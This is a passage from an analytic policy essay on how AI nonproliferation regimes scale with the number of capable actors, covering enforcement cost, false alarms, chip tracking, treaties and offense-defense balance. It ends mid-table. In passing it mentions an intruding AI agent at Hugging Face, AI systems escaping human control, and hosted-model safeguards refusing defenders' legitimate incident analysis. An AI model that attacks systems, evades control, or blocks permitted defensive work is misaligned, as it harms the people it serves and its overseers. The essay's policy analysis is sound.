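An average is a poor guide when there are very few actors. In the table, two actors need no regime, but that result averages over two cases. With so few actors, *m* is the chance that a given actor is bad. If *m* is 1%, there is a 98% chance that neither actor is bad and no regime is needed. In the other 2% of cases, at least one is bad, and a single bad actor causes 0.05 catastrophes a year, which would require a regime strength of 98%. Finding out which case holds would be more useful than imposing moderate controls on both actors, and with two actors it is feasible.

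The formula also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, but real attackers share methods. If somebody publishes a way around a safeguard, the regime misses every attempt until someone closes the gap. An otherwise perfect regime could be down for about a week a year and still stop 98% of attempts on average. To stop 99.98%, or all but one in 5,000, it could be down for less than two hours. These limits assume that attempts arrive evenly through the year, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* does. Attackers would hurry to use a gap while it lasted, so the real limits would be shorter.

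The risk is also higher than an average suggests when some actors are more dangerous than others. Sotos mentions the extreme case of somebody who learns the technique in order to use it. That person's *P* is 1, and one such person is enough, however peaceful the rest are.

The most uncertain input is *m*, the share of bad actors. The next table changes only this input, from 1% down to one in a million, the share Bostrom finds plausible for people whom no punishment can deter.

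| Capable actors | *m* = 1% | *m* = 0.01% | *m* = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% | 98% | 0% |
| 1 million | 99.9998% | 99.98% | 98% |

A hundredfold error in *m* matters as much as a hundredfold error in *N*, and estimates of *m* could easily be wrong by that much. The expected number of catastrophes depends on the mean of *m*, which can be far above the middle of its plausible range. Suppose the share is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The mean is 2.8%, mostly because of the highest value, and for 100 actors it implies a regime strength of 99.3%. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 0.3%, which implies a strength of only 94%. A regime of that strength would permit almost nine times the tolerated rate on average. Somebody who is unsure about *m* should therefore want a stronger regime than their best guess suggests,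 provided that the extra strength has few drawbacks, which is often not the case.

No government will live long enough to learn from its own record whether the regime is strong enough. To be 95% confident that the regime misses no more than one attempt in 50, an inspector would have to see it stop about 150 in a row. With 100 actors and one attempt every ten years, that takes 1,500 years. With 10,000 actors there are ten attempts a year, but the regime can then miss no more than one in 5,000, so the inspector has to see about 15,000 stopped in a row, which also takes 1,500 years. In general, the wait is 3*q*/*L* years, regardless of *N*. Governments therefore have to judge the regime by staged attacks and near misses.

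Sotos's formula also leaves out how people react to failed or partial attempts. A frightened society would probably strengthen its regime after a small attack, which would make the formula too pessimistic. Bostrom expects a first success to inspire imitators, which would make it too optimistic. Which effect is larger probably depends on the type of attack. Computer attacks vary in size, and the small ones give defenders plenty of practice, but an engineered pandemic might come without a small one first.

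### From numbers to kinds of regime

The formula gives a strength and not an institution. Matching the two takes judgment, and the boundaries that follow are rough.

With up to about ten actors, the natural regime is an agreement among them, with enough inspection to learn who is breaking it. A Carnegie Endowment proposal for frontier AI regulation (2025) starts from the fact that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and argues that the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks. This fits the two-actor case, where knowledge is more useful than uniform control.

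*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies chips with built-in means of enforcing agreements, works out when two states would keep an agreement not to race. In its example, it assumes that winning the race is worth at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that racing has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state then gains by cheating only if it believes its chance of winning is above 74%, since 0.74 × 1.5 × 0.9 is about 1. The paper supports the 10% figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and argues that the risk would be higher without coordination.

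Few states would be confident that they could win by cheating, which is encouraging when there are only two parties. But the chance that at least one would be confident rises with the number of parties. If each independently had a 5% chance of believing it could win by cheating, the chance that all of them would prefer to keep the bargain would be 90% with two parties, 77% with five, 54% with twelve and 8% with fifty.

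A regime for dozens of actors can't depend on all of them wanting it, and licensing with inspection seems the better fit. With the illustrative values, a regime for fifty actors needs a strength of 96%. Companies and laboratories have premises to inspect, staff who might report a problem, and a licence they would hate to lose. Licensing alone can cover far more people, since governments license millions of doctors, but medical licensing doesn't need to stop 99.8% of the holders who mean harm.

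With thousands of actors, the regime needs controls that work without an inspector present, built into the chips or into the hosted service through which people reach a model. Such a regime depends less on the number of users than on the number of suppliers, because a few suppliers can agree among themselves even when their customers can't. MIRI's governance team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could enforce its proposed halt to superintelligence development without the whole world joining. The approach fails for models that run on hardware people already own, as open-weight models eventually do.

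When millions have the capability, the remaining options are to monitor individuals, as in Bostrom's thought experiment with wearable cameras, or to let the capability spread and reduce the harm people can do with it. Sytsma recommends using the delay from export and cloud controls to build defences around the specific inputs an attacker needs besides the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise describes nonproliferation as a temporary measure that gives governments time to stockpile protective equipment and toughen infrastructure.

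In the formula, these defences lower *q*. With the illustrative values, a regime facing a million actors could miss no more than one attempt in 500,000, which no institution could plausibly manage. If defences cut *q* from 0.5 to 0.005, the regime could miss one in 5,000. That is still very demanding, so defences would have to provide most of the protection against this kind of actor.

These boundaries depend on *m*. Under Righetti's central estimate, the regime would need a strength of about 90% against a pool of nearly a million. Screening DNA orders and putting safeguards on hosted models might conceivably achieve that, so lone biological attackers could need a milder regime than their numbers suggest. If Montague is right, biology needs the regime suited to a few large actors, however many people can use the tools. Reckless companies and profit-seeking hackers are surely a much larger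 share of their groups than mass murderers are of theirs, so the stricter reading is more reasonable for them.

Because *N* differs between capabilities, a government will need several of these regimes at once. In the summer of 2026, rules about which customers to admit could still cover the hijacking of Chrome. Kimi K3 could sometimes carry out attacks on small company networks, and the better remedy for those was probably to defend the networks.

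## Why enforcement gets harder as the pool grows

A growing pool of capable actors raises the strength a regime needs and also makes any given strength harder to achieve. If the pool grows from 100 actors to 10,000, the regime has to watch a hundred times as many, and no government is likely to give it a hundred times the staff.

### Falling costs and the enforcement burden

In Sytsma's economic model for RAND, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability, the price drops, so more actors find it worth acquiring. Enforcement has to hold back any demand beyond what the regime will tolerate. As that excess grows, it may require more enforcement than the regime can sustain.

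Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten groups would pay at least $100 million for a dangerous capability, 100 would pay at least $10 million, and 1,000 would pay at least $1 million. The price starts at $100 million and falls by two-thirds each year. The government licenses 20 groups and spends $1 million a year to keep out each of the others.

| Years from now | Price | Groups that would buy | Groups to keep out | Yearly cost of enforcement |
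|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $33 million | 30 | 10 | $10 million |
| 2 | $11 million | 90 | 70 | $70 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 270 | 250 | $250 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | 810 | 790 | $790 million |

A budget of $200 million a year stops being enough late in the third year. Doubling it would add about seven months, and export controls that doubled the price of the capability would add nearly eight. If the government instead found a method that also cost $10 million for the first ten groups, but whose cost only doubled each time the number of groups quadrupled, the original budget would last about five and a half years.

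Sytsma argues that export controls and rules on cloud access delay proliferation for a limited time, and he advises governments to extend that delay by investing in enforcement whose cost grows slowly with the number of actors they monitor. He also finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once and that policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable.

Raising the price mainly affects actors who were already close to deciding against the capability. In the example, doubling the price after two years would deter 45 of the 90 interested groups, leaving the 45 willing to pay most. That is worrying if malicious groups want the capability more than other groups. A poor terrorist cell might still drop out early, however much its members wanted the capability, because it can only spend what it has.

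Users can also switch to another source. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models people and organisations choosing between channels that society can monitor and channels that it can't. It examines when changing the relative prices steers them as intended, when it achieves little, and when it makes uncontrolled spread worse. If a hosted model requires weeks of identity checks, for example, a small biology company may download an open model instead, and nobody will see how it uses that model.

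Some actors will distil a stronger model even if doing so becomes more expensive, because the benefit is so large. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove this incentive, even if they make distillation more expensive or the copies worse. Broader policy tools might be necessary.

### False alarms

Suppose a government monitors one million actors, ten of whom are bad. Its test flags 99% of the bad actors and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This produces about ten true flags and 10,000 false ones, so only about one flag in a thousand identifies a bad actor. If an investigator needs a week to clear each flag, a single round of monitoring would occupy 200 investigators for a year. Most of them will not see a real case that year, and they will probably become careless.

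With the same ten bad actors in a pool of 1,000, the same test would produce ten true flags and ten false ones. Two investigators could check all twenty in ten weeks.

Requiring several tests to agree greatly reduces false alarms if the tests' errors are independent. If the government investigates only people whom two such tests both flag, false alarms fall from 10,000 to 100, and with three tests they fall to about one. But each extra test gives a bad actor another chance to go undetected. Two tests together catch 98% of the bad actors and three catch 97%, while a pool of 10,000 already required a strength of 99.98% on the illustrative figures. If the government instead investigated anyone whom either of two tests flagged, it would catch 99.99% of the bad actors but have nearly 20,000 false alarms to clear.

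The errors may not be independent either. A vaccine researcher who asks a model about dangerous viruses, orders genetic material and buys laboratory equipment could set off all three tests for the same innocent reason.

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026) recommends looking for actions that seem harmless separately but together form a clear warning. No company, agency or country could do this alone, because each sees only some of the actions. The recommendation therefore depends on AI companies, DNA suppliers and governments sharing information about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

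### Looking for hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of international AI agreements into three tasks. Inspectors must keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules, track new chips until they reach a monitored site, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. As violations require less computing power, more actors can commit them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared chips fails first.

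Smaller data centres are harder to spot by their cooling equipment. One with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers look out of place on a building that size, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

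The smaller the data centres inspectors must monitor, the more of them there are to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, inspectors would visit 3 to 13 innocent sites if they checked those above 10 megawatts, and 100 to 300 if they checked those above 0.1 megawatts. If they had only electricity records, their list would also include ordinary businesses that use as much power as a small data centre. The United States alone has millions of these businesses, and each million would produce 10,000 false alarms.

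The boundary of 10,000 H100s rests mainly on one study. Software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the study's sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the reliance on this study and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but no one in the study was trying to hide a data centre. They think a site of 100,000 H100s would be hard to conceal, but that inspectors could not completely rule out even one that large. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect much of the rest to be traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

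MIRI's proposed agreement to prevent superintelligence would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which are far too small for satellites to pick out. For most small sites, it would have to rely on sales records, informants and honest declarations. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that governments may need rules this strict because developers are learning to train models across many separate small clusters.

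Preventing people from running a dangerous model would be even harder. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, estimates that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A developer also cannot prove to a suspicious rival that it has deleted every copy of a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

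Copying a model or running one on a few chips is close to unverifiable, and these are the activities open to the most actors. The biggest training runs are easier to monitor because they happen in buildings that satellites can see. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", in contrast to nuclear weapons, which require large enrichment plants and detectable materials, but that description is too strong for the biggest training runs.

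### The least careful country

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of problem with a circular island where each inhabitant owns a wedge of land and builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. In a storm, the sea floods in over the lowest dike, so the least careful inhabitant determines how well everyone is protected. Economists call such protection a weakest-link good. Scott Barrett, in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, applies the idea to smallpox, which the world could eradicate only if every country stopped its spread. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

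Publishing open weights comes close to a pure weakest-link problem. If 19 countries forbid developers to publish a dangerous model and a developer in the twentieth legally publishes it, people in all twenty can download it. Barnett makes the same point about development, that a catastrophically dangerous system would threaten the whole world wherever someone built it.

Other controls depend less on the worst performer. Suppose 19 countries each stop 99% of attempts and the twentieth, home to 5% of the capable actors, stops none. If attackers stay where they are, the regime still stops about 94% of attempts overall. If they can all work through the lax country's cloud companies, it stops almost none. But even 94% is inadequate for a large pool. If a regime facing 10,000 actors is allowed to miss only one attempt in 5,000, two actors living somewhere without controls are enough to use up that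 allowance.

Free-riding is less attractive with weakest-link goods. An inhabitant who neglects his dike floods his own land too, whereas a country that lets others cut carbon emissions still benefits from their cuts. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to help poor ones with their defences. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* applies this reasoning to rival states. Each has to make its AI industry transparent before it can prove that it is complying with an agreement, and the agreement's feasibility depends on the state that finds transparency more burdensome. RAND therefore suggests that a state consider giving its rival technical help or sharing monitoring systems.

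This advantage disappears if the least careful government doesn't believe in the danger, or profits by attracting companies that other countries have turned away. *The Tragedy of Productivity* also observes that leading in AI brings prestige, so restraint can look like weakness. By contrast, governments that keep chemical weapons face a strong taboo.

### Treaties with holdouts

Under the unilateralist's curse, any one of many well-meaning actors can release a dangerous model, so the most optimistic actor decides the outcome. The curse works in reverse when a group needs everyone to act. Any one of many states can undermine a ban by staying out, so the outcome depends on the most reluctant state.

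If each required state has a 95% chance of joining and complying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do so is 77% with five states, 36% with twenty, and 8% with fifty.

| States that must all comply | 95% likely each | 99% likely each | 99.9% likely each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 193 (all UN members) | 0.005% | 14% | 82% |

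Compliance also has to last. If each of five states has a 95% chance of complying in any given year, independent of the other states and years, the chance that all five comply for ten years straight is only about 8%.

By this reasoning, a treaty that needed every country would almost never work, but several treaties have worked without universal membership. Some countries remain outside the NPT, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere and tested there for years afterward, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped.

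The table is too pessimistic partly because governments don't decide independently. Barnett thinks that an AI agreement could begin with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. The calculation then has two decisive parties instead of fifty, though he warns that agreement would become harder if AI development spread to more countries or if fewer countries stayed aligned with either power. Members can also discourage countries from staying out. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer barred trade in the restricted chemicals with countries that had not joined, and every country eventually joined.

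Most importantly, these treaties did not need every state to take part. A French or Chinese test added fallout but did not undo the benefit of the other states' restraint. If each of twenty states independently has a 95% chance of complying, an agreement that can tolerate two holdouts has a 92% chance of success, compared with 36% for one that needs all twenty. With fifty states and a tolerance of five holdouts, the chance is 96%.

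An AI agreement can tolerate a holdout only if the holdout's actions do limited damage. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but that the regime could become infeasible if those states had enough untracked chips. A holdout that publishes a dangerous model does far more damage than one that keeps it secret. Even the NPT had some trouble with holdouts spreading technology, as when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

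The test-ban negotiations also show that a treaty can end up leaving out what is hard to verify. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*. Inspections would have helped because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but more inspections would also have meant more opportunities for spying. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection. An AI agreement might similarly cover large training runs and leave out small ones, even though far more actors can carry out small ones.

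### Deterrence for states, denial for everyone else

States and terrorists respond to different pressures, so the type of actor matters as well as the number. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommends that the major powers deter one another and deny capability to rogue actors.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly of power through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. This deterrence depends on each state knowing what its rivals are building and what response a given step would provoke. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend openness about data centres, clear warnings about escalation, and building the data centres away from cities.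 The threat of sabotage would not deter a terrorist group with no data centres, so they also recommend keeping dangerous chips, model weights and unrestricted capabilities out of terrorists' hands.

Deterrence is easiest with few states. Two rivals form one pair that must watch each other, five form ten pairs, and twenty form 190. With more states, it is also harder to tell who committed a violation, and leaders have more chances to mistake an innocent project for a dangerous one, which could lead to an attack on another country.

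Enforcement may also fail when the stakes are highest. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first choose how much oversight to impose on their AI industries. They then decide repeatedly whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret, until one of them achieves AGI. Fear of sharing in a catastrophe deters some cheating, but only the prospect of detection can deter cheating meant simply to get there first. As AGI approaches, less time remains in which to punish a cheat. Suppose cheating is worth 50 units to a state and its rivals can impose a penalty of five units a month. With a year left, the threatened penalty totals 60 units, which is enough to deter cheating, but with nine months left it totals only 45. RAND recommends preparing early for this by setting up penalties and rewards that would still apply after AGI arrives.

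Barnett also considers the objection that leaders may be unwilling to use force, so their rivals will not take the threat seriously. He answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably also be worried enough to enforce the agreement. This is plausible when the agreement is signed, but a new leader might be less worried after ten uneventful years.

Denial has different weaknesses. Commey notes that it is often unclear whether current access controls constrain the actors of greatest concern. He also criticises rules that depend only on a model's capability, because two equally capable models can call for different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of them.

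The division between states and everyone else also leaves out some of the most dangerous actors. RAND's biosecurity report finds that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone attacker with little money or skill, while a well-funded group or a state programme is harder to stop this way and may respond better to higher costs or a greater risk of being caught. But Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a leader whom threats could not deter. A group like that can get around many attempts to cut off its materials and information, and threats would deter only members who still had something to lose. To stop it, a government probably has to rely on the police finding it before it attacks, which is easier when only a few groups have the means.

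### Controls that depend on a few suppliers

The effort needed to enforce a control grows slowly with the number of capable actors if the control applies to something they all need and few suppliers sell. Advanced chips are the best example. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites.

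Chip tracking holds up better than the search for hidden data centres as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because inspectors track every chip whether a violation takes 100,000 or 100. A lower threshold would still make it easier to steal enough chips in transit, and secret factories would become more feasible if simpler chips were sufficient. Koopmanschap and Barten expect even those factories to be easier to find than the small data centres they would supply. If no new chips escape tracking, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins.

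Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem, and Barnett warns that governments might stockpile more if they saw a ban coming. He recommends chips that work only if they report their location. He also recommends steering small customers towards cloud services instead of selling them chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres and reduce the number of sites to inspect without reducing the number of users.

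Once a dangerous model runs on hardware that people already own, governments have to rely on securing the other inputs an attacker needs. Sytsma thinks these may stay scarce after the models no longer are. For a biological weapon, they include genetic material and laboratory supplies. The nine measures in RAND's biosecurity report include screening orders for these materials, safeguards on models, monitoring of how models are used, and a faster response to outbreaks.

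Such screening also reduces the number of false alarms. Suppose all ten bad actors in the pool of one million must order a particular material, but only 2,000 of the harmless actors have any reason to order it. The test that produced 10,000 false flags would then produce 20, and it would still flag all ten bad actors.

The method suits biology better than cyberattacks, which need little besides a computer and a target. It also depends on every significant supplier taking part, and RAND finds that several of its nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, but governments have a better chance of persuading a few dozen companies than a million users.

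How long controls can delay an actor depends on how fast the cost of reproducing a capability falls. If controls make a capability ten times as expensive, they delay a buyer with a fixed budget by about two years when the cost falls threefold a year, and by less than seven months when it falls sixtyfold. RAND expects some biosecurity safeguards to take years to build, test and put into use. A government that starts on them only when its chip controls begin to leak will probably finish too late, and Barnett doubts anyone will be able to recognise the point of no return before passing it.

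## When more capable actors make the world safer

If one capable actor in a hundred is malicious or reckless, the other 99 may be hospitals, software companies, universities and public health agencies. The calculations so far have left out the protection these actors can provide. Some will use AI to find weak points and repair them before anyone attacks, and rivals can keep one another from abusing what they have built. A regime that keeps a capability from almost everyone also keeps it from actors who would make the world safer.

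### The case for wider access

Toner sets out the argument for strict nonproliferation in five steps and accepts the first four: AI is advancing fast; it could make massively harmful attacks much easier; enough people want to carry out such attacks that some will try; and nobody can reliably stop them at present, and one success could be catastrophic. She rejects the fifth step, that the only way to manage the danger is to keep the models from spreading.

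Her alternative relies on what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast that AI will soon have a dangerous ability and the day when that ability is widely available. Governments and companies would use the buffer to strengthen power grids, plan how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack, and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. They can lengthen it by forecasting earlier or by delaying the spread. If forecasters see an ability coming a year before the leading developer achieves it, and open models follow six months later, the buffer is 18 months. Holding back open models for another year would make it 30 months.

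Toner therefore supports some restriction, as long as it is temporary and people use the time to prepare, but she does not promise that this will be enough. She says she would not like humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a struggle to control superintelligent systems.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor urge policymakers to reject nonproliferation, partly because a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud, so restricting such emails would block a great deal of honest work. They therefore prefer defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and browsers that block malicious sites.

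They also argue that defenders often gain more from powerful tools than attackers do. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay on extraordinary government intervention cites the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

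This history is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the upper hand for a time in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Their examples show that defenders can win, but not how much defenders must gain before a larger pool of actors is safer than a small one.

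### How much the defenders must help

In the formula for regime strength, the yearly number of catastrophes is proportional to *N* × *q*, where *q* is the chance that an attempt nobody stops will succeed. Suppose *q* falls as the pool grows, because defenders multiply too, and that it falls in proportion to *N*^(−*β*). The risk then changes as

*N* × *N*^(−*β*) = *N*^(1−*β*)

More actors reduce the risk only if *β* is above 1, meaning each doubling of the number of actors more than halves an attempt's chance of success.

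The table shows what happens when the pool grows from 100 to 10,000 actors. It uses the same illustrative inputs as the earlier calculation, in which 100 actors would cause 0.05 catastrophes a year without a regime and society tolerates 0.001.

| *β* | Change in risk | Catastrophes a year with no regime | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times higher | 5 | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 10 times higher | 0.5 | 99.8% |
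| 1 | none | 0.05 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 10 times lower | 0.005 | 80% |
| 2 | 100 times lower | 0.0005 | 0% |

In every row, 99% of the actors mean no harm, so a large majority of defenders does not by itself determine whether the risk rises or falls. When *β* is 0.5, the newcomers cut each attempt's chance of success by nine tenths, but the risk still rises tenfold because there are a hundred times as many attempts.

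When *β* is 1.5, the larger pool is safer, but it still needs a regime that stops 80% of attempts. Someone can therefore believe both that wider access reduces the danger and that governments should restrict it somewhat.

### Software flaws

The best evidence on how *β* behaves comes from work on military strategy. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws known to an attacker but not to the defender.

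Suppose a system has *V* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random, and defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers are then left with, on average,

*A* × (1 − *D*/*V*)

usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attackers have nine they can use. If each side finds 50, they have 25. If each finds 90, they are back to nine, and if each finds all 100, they have none. More effort on both sides helps the attackers first and the defenders later.

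Garfinkel and Dafoe did not write about *β*, but their model implies a value for it. Let *f* be the share of flaws that defenders find. If effort on both sides grows with the number of actors, then at any moment

*β* = *f* / (1 − *f*)

*β* is 0.5 when defenders find a third of the flaws, 1 when they find half, and 1.5 when they find 60%. Wider access to tools for finding flaws makes software safer only after defenders have found more than half of the flaws.

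In the past, attackers and defenders probably each found well under half of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that when a defender finds a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found the same one. The most sophisticated study available in 2019 supported his claim, though not conclusively. If the two sides rarely find the same flaws, each is probably finding only a small share, and *β* is close to zero.

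AI could change this by raising the share of flaws that defenders find, although they have to find flaws faster than developers add them. It could also lead both sides to the same flaws. In the model the searches are random, but two people who run the same automated tool on the same program may get much the same list. In the extreme case, a defender who runs the attacker's tool first leaves the attacker nothing to exploit. This is a good argument for letting many defenders use whatever AI model the attackers are likely to have.

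But finding a flaw protects people only after they install a fix, which is why GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox using repairs that Mozilla had already published. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to speed up the steps after discovery. It is meant to collect AI-assisted reports of flaws, check them and send them to the people who defend critical infrastructure. The announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

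Even so, software is the area where *β* is most likely to be high. One person can write a patch that protects a billion machines, so a single additional defender can do a great deal of good.

### Harms that extra defenders do less to prevent

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions under which growth on both sides eventually favours defence. Two are especially demanding. A defender who fully protects a weak point must be able to defeat an attack there, and it must be possible to protect every weak point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires one at each missile, on average two missiles in ten get through, or 20 in 100. The defence stops the same share however large both arsenals become, so *β* is zero.

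They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Such attacks seem closer to missiles than to software, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and a thousand more biologists with a good AI model would not shorten all of those steps a thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that restricting dangerous materials and equipment works against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. This is true, but that protection comes from the limited number of suppliers, so it would be just as strong if only a few people had the model.

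AI systems that escape human control are an even harder case, since if training a powerful enough system is itself dangerous, a well-meaning actor who trains one for defence adds to the danger. Toner says her argument does not cover this risk, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of new tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

Defenders learn most from frequent, survivable failures. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that the ability to withstand and recover from AI incidents could become a lasting advantage for companies and countries. A country that adopted advanced AI later but handled its accidents better could overtake an earlier adopter. Most of the incidents he considers cost millions to billions of dollars and fall well below a national catastrophe. His argument is convincing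 for incidents of that size, but we can infer little from it about harms that people cannot survive often enough to learn from.

### Whom does a restriction delay?

The value of *β* also depends on who can still get a model when its developer withholds it. Commey separates three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it, or use a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect systems, often with little money and no other source for a model.

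His main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. Each group finds a substitute at its own constant average rate, *λ*, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). If a release would be equally useful to either group without a substitute, the capability it adds for each group after *t* years is proportional to that chance, so the slower group gains more.

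A release can also help adversaries more than defenders. If defenders find a substitute within eight months on average and adversaries take five years, a release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability as to defenders' after one year. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, a release can add more to adversaries' capability even when they would find a substitute sooner than defenders.

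Safeguards on AI models hindered the defenders after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The company's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruding AI agent had done. It first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards and having a vetted model ready to run privately. Commey warns against reading much into a single incident with no controlled comparison.

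A developer can also try to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use a model before publishing it. This works only if the defenders are protected before the release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model. With Commey's illustrative figures, in which a defender needs about five months on average to put protections in place, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time and a three-month one 42%. A two-week head start, which is how long Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, would succeed 9% of the time.

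Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Publishing the weights with default safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the input ranges he chose, so they are not probabilities. When he narrowed or widened the ranges, the share for control varied from 8% to 32%. The more useful result is that control was best in only 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse but 38% of those with the most. Wider access therefore looks worst for the kind of harm that grows most directly with the number of users.

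His model leaves out important factors. It assumes that adversaries and defenders cannot learn from each other, and that each group either has an adequate substitute or has none. He lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute. Control can also be the better choice, however quickly adversaries find alternatives, if irreversible harm is given enough weight. The model is a good guide to what a developer should ask before a release, but it can't yet be used to find the answer for any particular AI system.

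### The danger of too few actors

The models of racing suggest merging teams. If all the teams merged into one project, it would have nobody to race, but nobody outside it would have comparable ability to notice its mistakes or resist its abuses.

Some of the dangers of having few capable actors are technical. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that when many products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, much as worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They add that if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the access that deep safety research requires. The political dangers could be worse. Commey lists surveillance, censorship, discriminatory refusal of service and political capture among the risks of controlled access, although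 his model combines them into a single cost.

Additional capable projects make some harms more likely and others less likely. If one project can cause a harm alone, for example by releasing something dangerous, each additional project is another chance for it to happen. But a project that tries to seize power has to overcome everyone who could stop it, so additional projects make that harder.

Suppose each project has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe on its own and a 10% chance of trying to seize power. Suppose also each rival independently has a 70% chance of stopping such an attempt, for instance by exposing it or by giving its own technology to the courts and the army.

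| Projects | A project causes a catastrophe alone | A project seizes power | Either |
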